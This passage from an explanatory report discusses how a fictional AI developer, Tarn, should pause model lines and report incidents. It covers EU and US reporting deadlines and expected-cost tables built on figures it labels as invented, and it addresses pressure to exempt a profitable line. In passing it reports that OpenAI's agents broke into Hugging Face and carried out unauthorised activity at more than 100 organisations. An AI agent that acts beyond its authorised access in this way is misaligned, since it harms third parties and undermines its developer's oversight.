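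Halting outside tests also creates a safety risk, because a company uses those tests to find dangerous skills. A long halt could let a model reach customers with an outdated assessment. Tarn's rule for partners therefore stops the release of any model whose required tests are on hold.

Anthropic also delayed pre-training (the first and usually largest stage of training) for new frontier models by six weeks. InfoCom, a Greek technology publication, reports that Anthropic said it decided on this delay independently of any security incident. The delay is therefore better evidence of how Anthropic paces development than of how it chooses what to stop after an incident.

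### Reporting while the cause is still unclear

The European Code of Practice sets deadlines according to the harm. They run from the day the developer becomes aware that its model was involved:

| What the model led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
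| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The developer must report an incident once it reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm, even without proof. It must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that.

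These deadlines are much shorter than most investigations. OpenAI took more than a month to publish its technical report on the July incident. Tarn should therefore send the first report with the cause marked as unknown, list the lines that might share that cause, and correct the list later. If staff waited until they were sure which lines had the fault, they could miss the deadline and leave the fault active.

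A deadline that runs from when a company becomes aware of an incident also favours companies that notice late. OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face on 11 July, but OpenAI did not connect them to the breach until 20 July, so a five-day deadline would have expired on 25 July, two weeks after the intrusion began. The Code might not have covered this incident, because a model that was never on the market caused most of it. Even so, because of such delays, a company should measure its own response time from when the harm began.

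Tarn also has to meet the American states' deadlines of 15 days or 72 hours. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, California requires the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Tarn's simplest policy is to prepare one report by the earliest deadline and adapt it for each authority.

An investigation can also uncover earlier incidents. After July, OpenAI reviewed its models' activity broadly, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Tarn's staff should likewise search the records of every line that shares the cause for earlier incidents.

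### The cost of stopping too little or too much

Suppose somebody uses Small in a serious attack, and staff need five days to find the cause. They think there is a 40% chance that the shared misuse classifier failed, in which case Frontier and General are exposed too. Otherwise the fault is in Small alone. If the classifier has failed and Frontier and General keep running, there is a 10% chance of another severe incident during the five days, which would cost Tarn and the public $3 billion. These figures are invented.

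The expected harm from leaving Frontier and General alone is:

0.4 × 0.1 × $3 billion = $120 million

Tarn can compare this with the revenue it would lose by stopping them. Stopping Next and taking down Open's download page would cost another $25 million, mostly in delayed research.

| Response for five days | Lost revenue and delay | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop Small only | $11 million | $120 million | $131 million |
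| Stop Frontier, General and Small | $64 million | None | $64 million |
| Stop all five lines | $89 million | None | $89 million |
| Stop Small, and block hacking and biology requests in Frontier and General | $16 million | $24 million | $40 million |

Stopping only Small is by far the worst choice. Stopping all five lines wastes $25 million, because Next and Open don't use the classifier. The last row is calculated on the assumption that blocking the two subjects would remove 80% of the danger and cost Frontier and General 10% of their revenue. This option covers every line that may share the fault but stops only the risky part of Frontier and General.

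If Tarn had to choose between stopping Small alone and stopping all three lines, the answer would depend on p, the chance that the classifier is to blame. Stopping the other two costs an extra $53 million, so it is worthwhile when:

p × 0.1 × $3 billion > $53 million, or p > 18%

Tarn doesn't need to think a shared fault is likely before widening the stop. It should repeat the calculation as evidence arrives. If tests on the second day reduce p to 5%, Tarn should let Frontier and General resume.

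The chance of another incident is the least certain figure. If it were a third as high, the partial restriction would still be cheapest, at $24 million, and stopping Small alone would cost less than stopping all three lines. If it were three times as high, the partial restriction would cost $88 million, so stopping all three lines would be best. An officer who suspects that attackers are already exploiting the fault should therefore stop all three.

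Lost revenue is also an imperfect measure of the harm a stop does to customers. Some will do their work a week later. Others may depend on General for something urgent and could lose more than they pay Tarn. Tarn should identify these customers beforehand and agree on a substitute with them, so that it doesn't have to choose between two kinds of harm during an incident.

### Pressure to exempt the line that earns most

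In this example, General accounts for $41 million of the revenue Tarn would lose in five days. Its manager could propose stopping Frontier and Small but not General. Suppose General also accounts for $80 million of the $120 million in expected harm because it has so many users. Exempting it would then leave everyone, including Tarn, $39 million worse off in total.

Tarn itself, however, might gain from the exemption. If outsiders would bear three quarters of the harm without compensation, the exemption would cost Tarn an expected $20 million and save it $41 million. Top management would then have a financial reason to agree with General's manager, so leaving the decision to the parent wouldn't be enough to prevent the exemption.

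The people deciding should therefore accept only arguments about the cause of the incident. General's manager may show that General doesn't use the faulty classifier, or that another safeguard catches the same requests. Central testers can check either claim. General's revenue has no bearing on whether it has the fault. Stopping General could harm users who rely on it, but that is a reason to keep those users connected under supervision, not to exempt the whole line.

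Tarn's rules for restarting let the chief risk officer block an exemption as well as a restart. Tarn should add that any exemption expires after 24 hours, and that the record must include the expected harm to outsiders and the name of the person who accepted that harm. The board's risk committee should see the record the same day. Blocking two subjects instead of fully stopping General would also help. This would cost General less, about $4 million in the example, so its manager would have much less reason to fight the order.

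Competition also makes it harder to stop a model line. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders wrote in a November essay that the September pause had put the company at a real competitive disadvantage, and that they often make such decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. The company proposed shared standards partly so that a cautious developer wouldn't lose business to a less cautious one.

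The pauses show that OpenAI will delay valuable research, but they are weaker evidence that it would switch off a product that is earning money. Its products stayed available during the July incident, and customers could still use GPT-6 Astra in September. The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra came closer to switching off a product, since it delayed a flagship update by nearly two months. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the replacement model arrived days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. A developer under that much pressure has good reason to decide before the next incident what evidence would make it stop its best-selling model.
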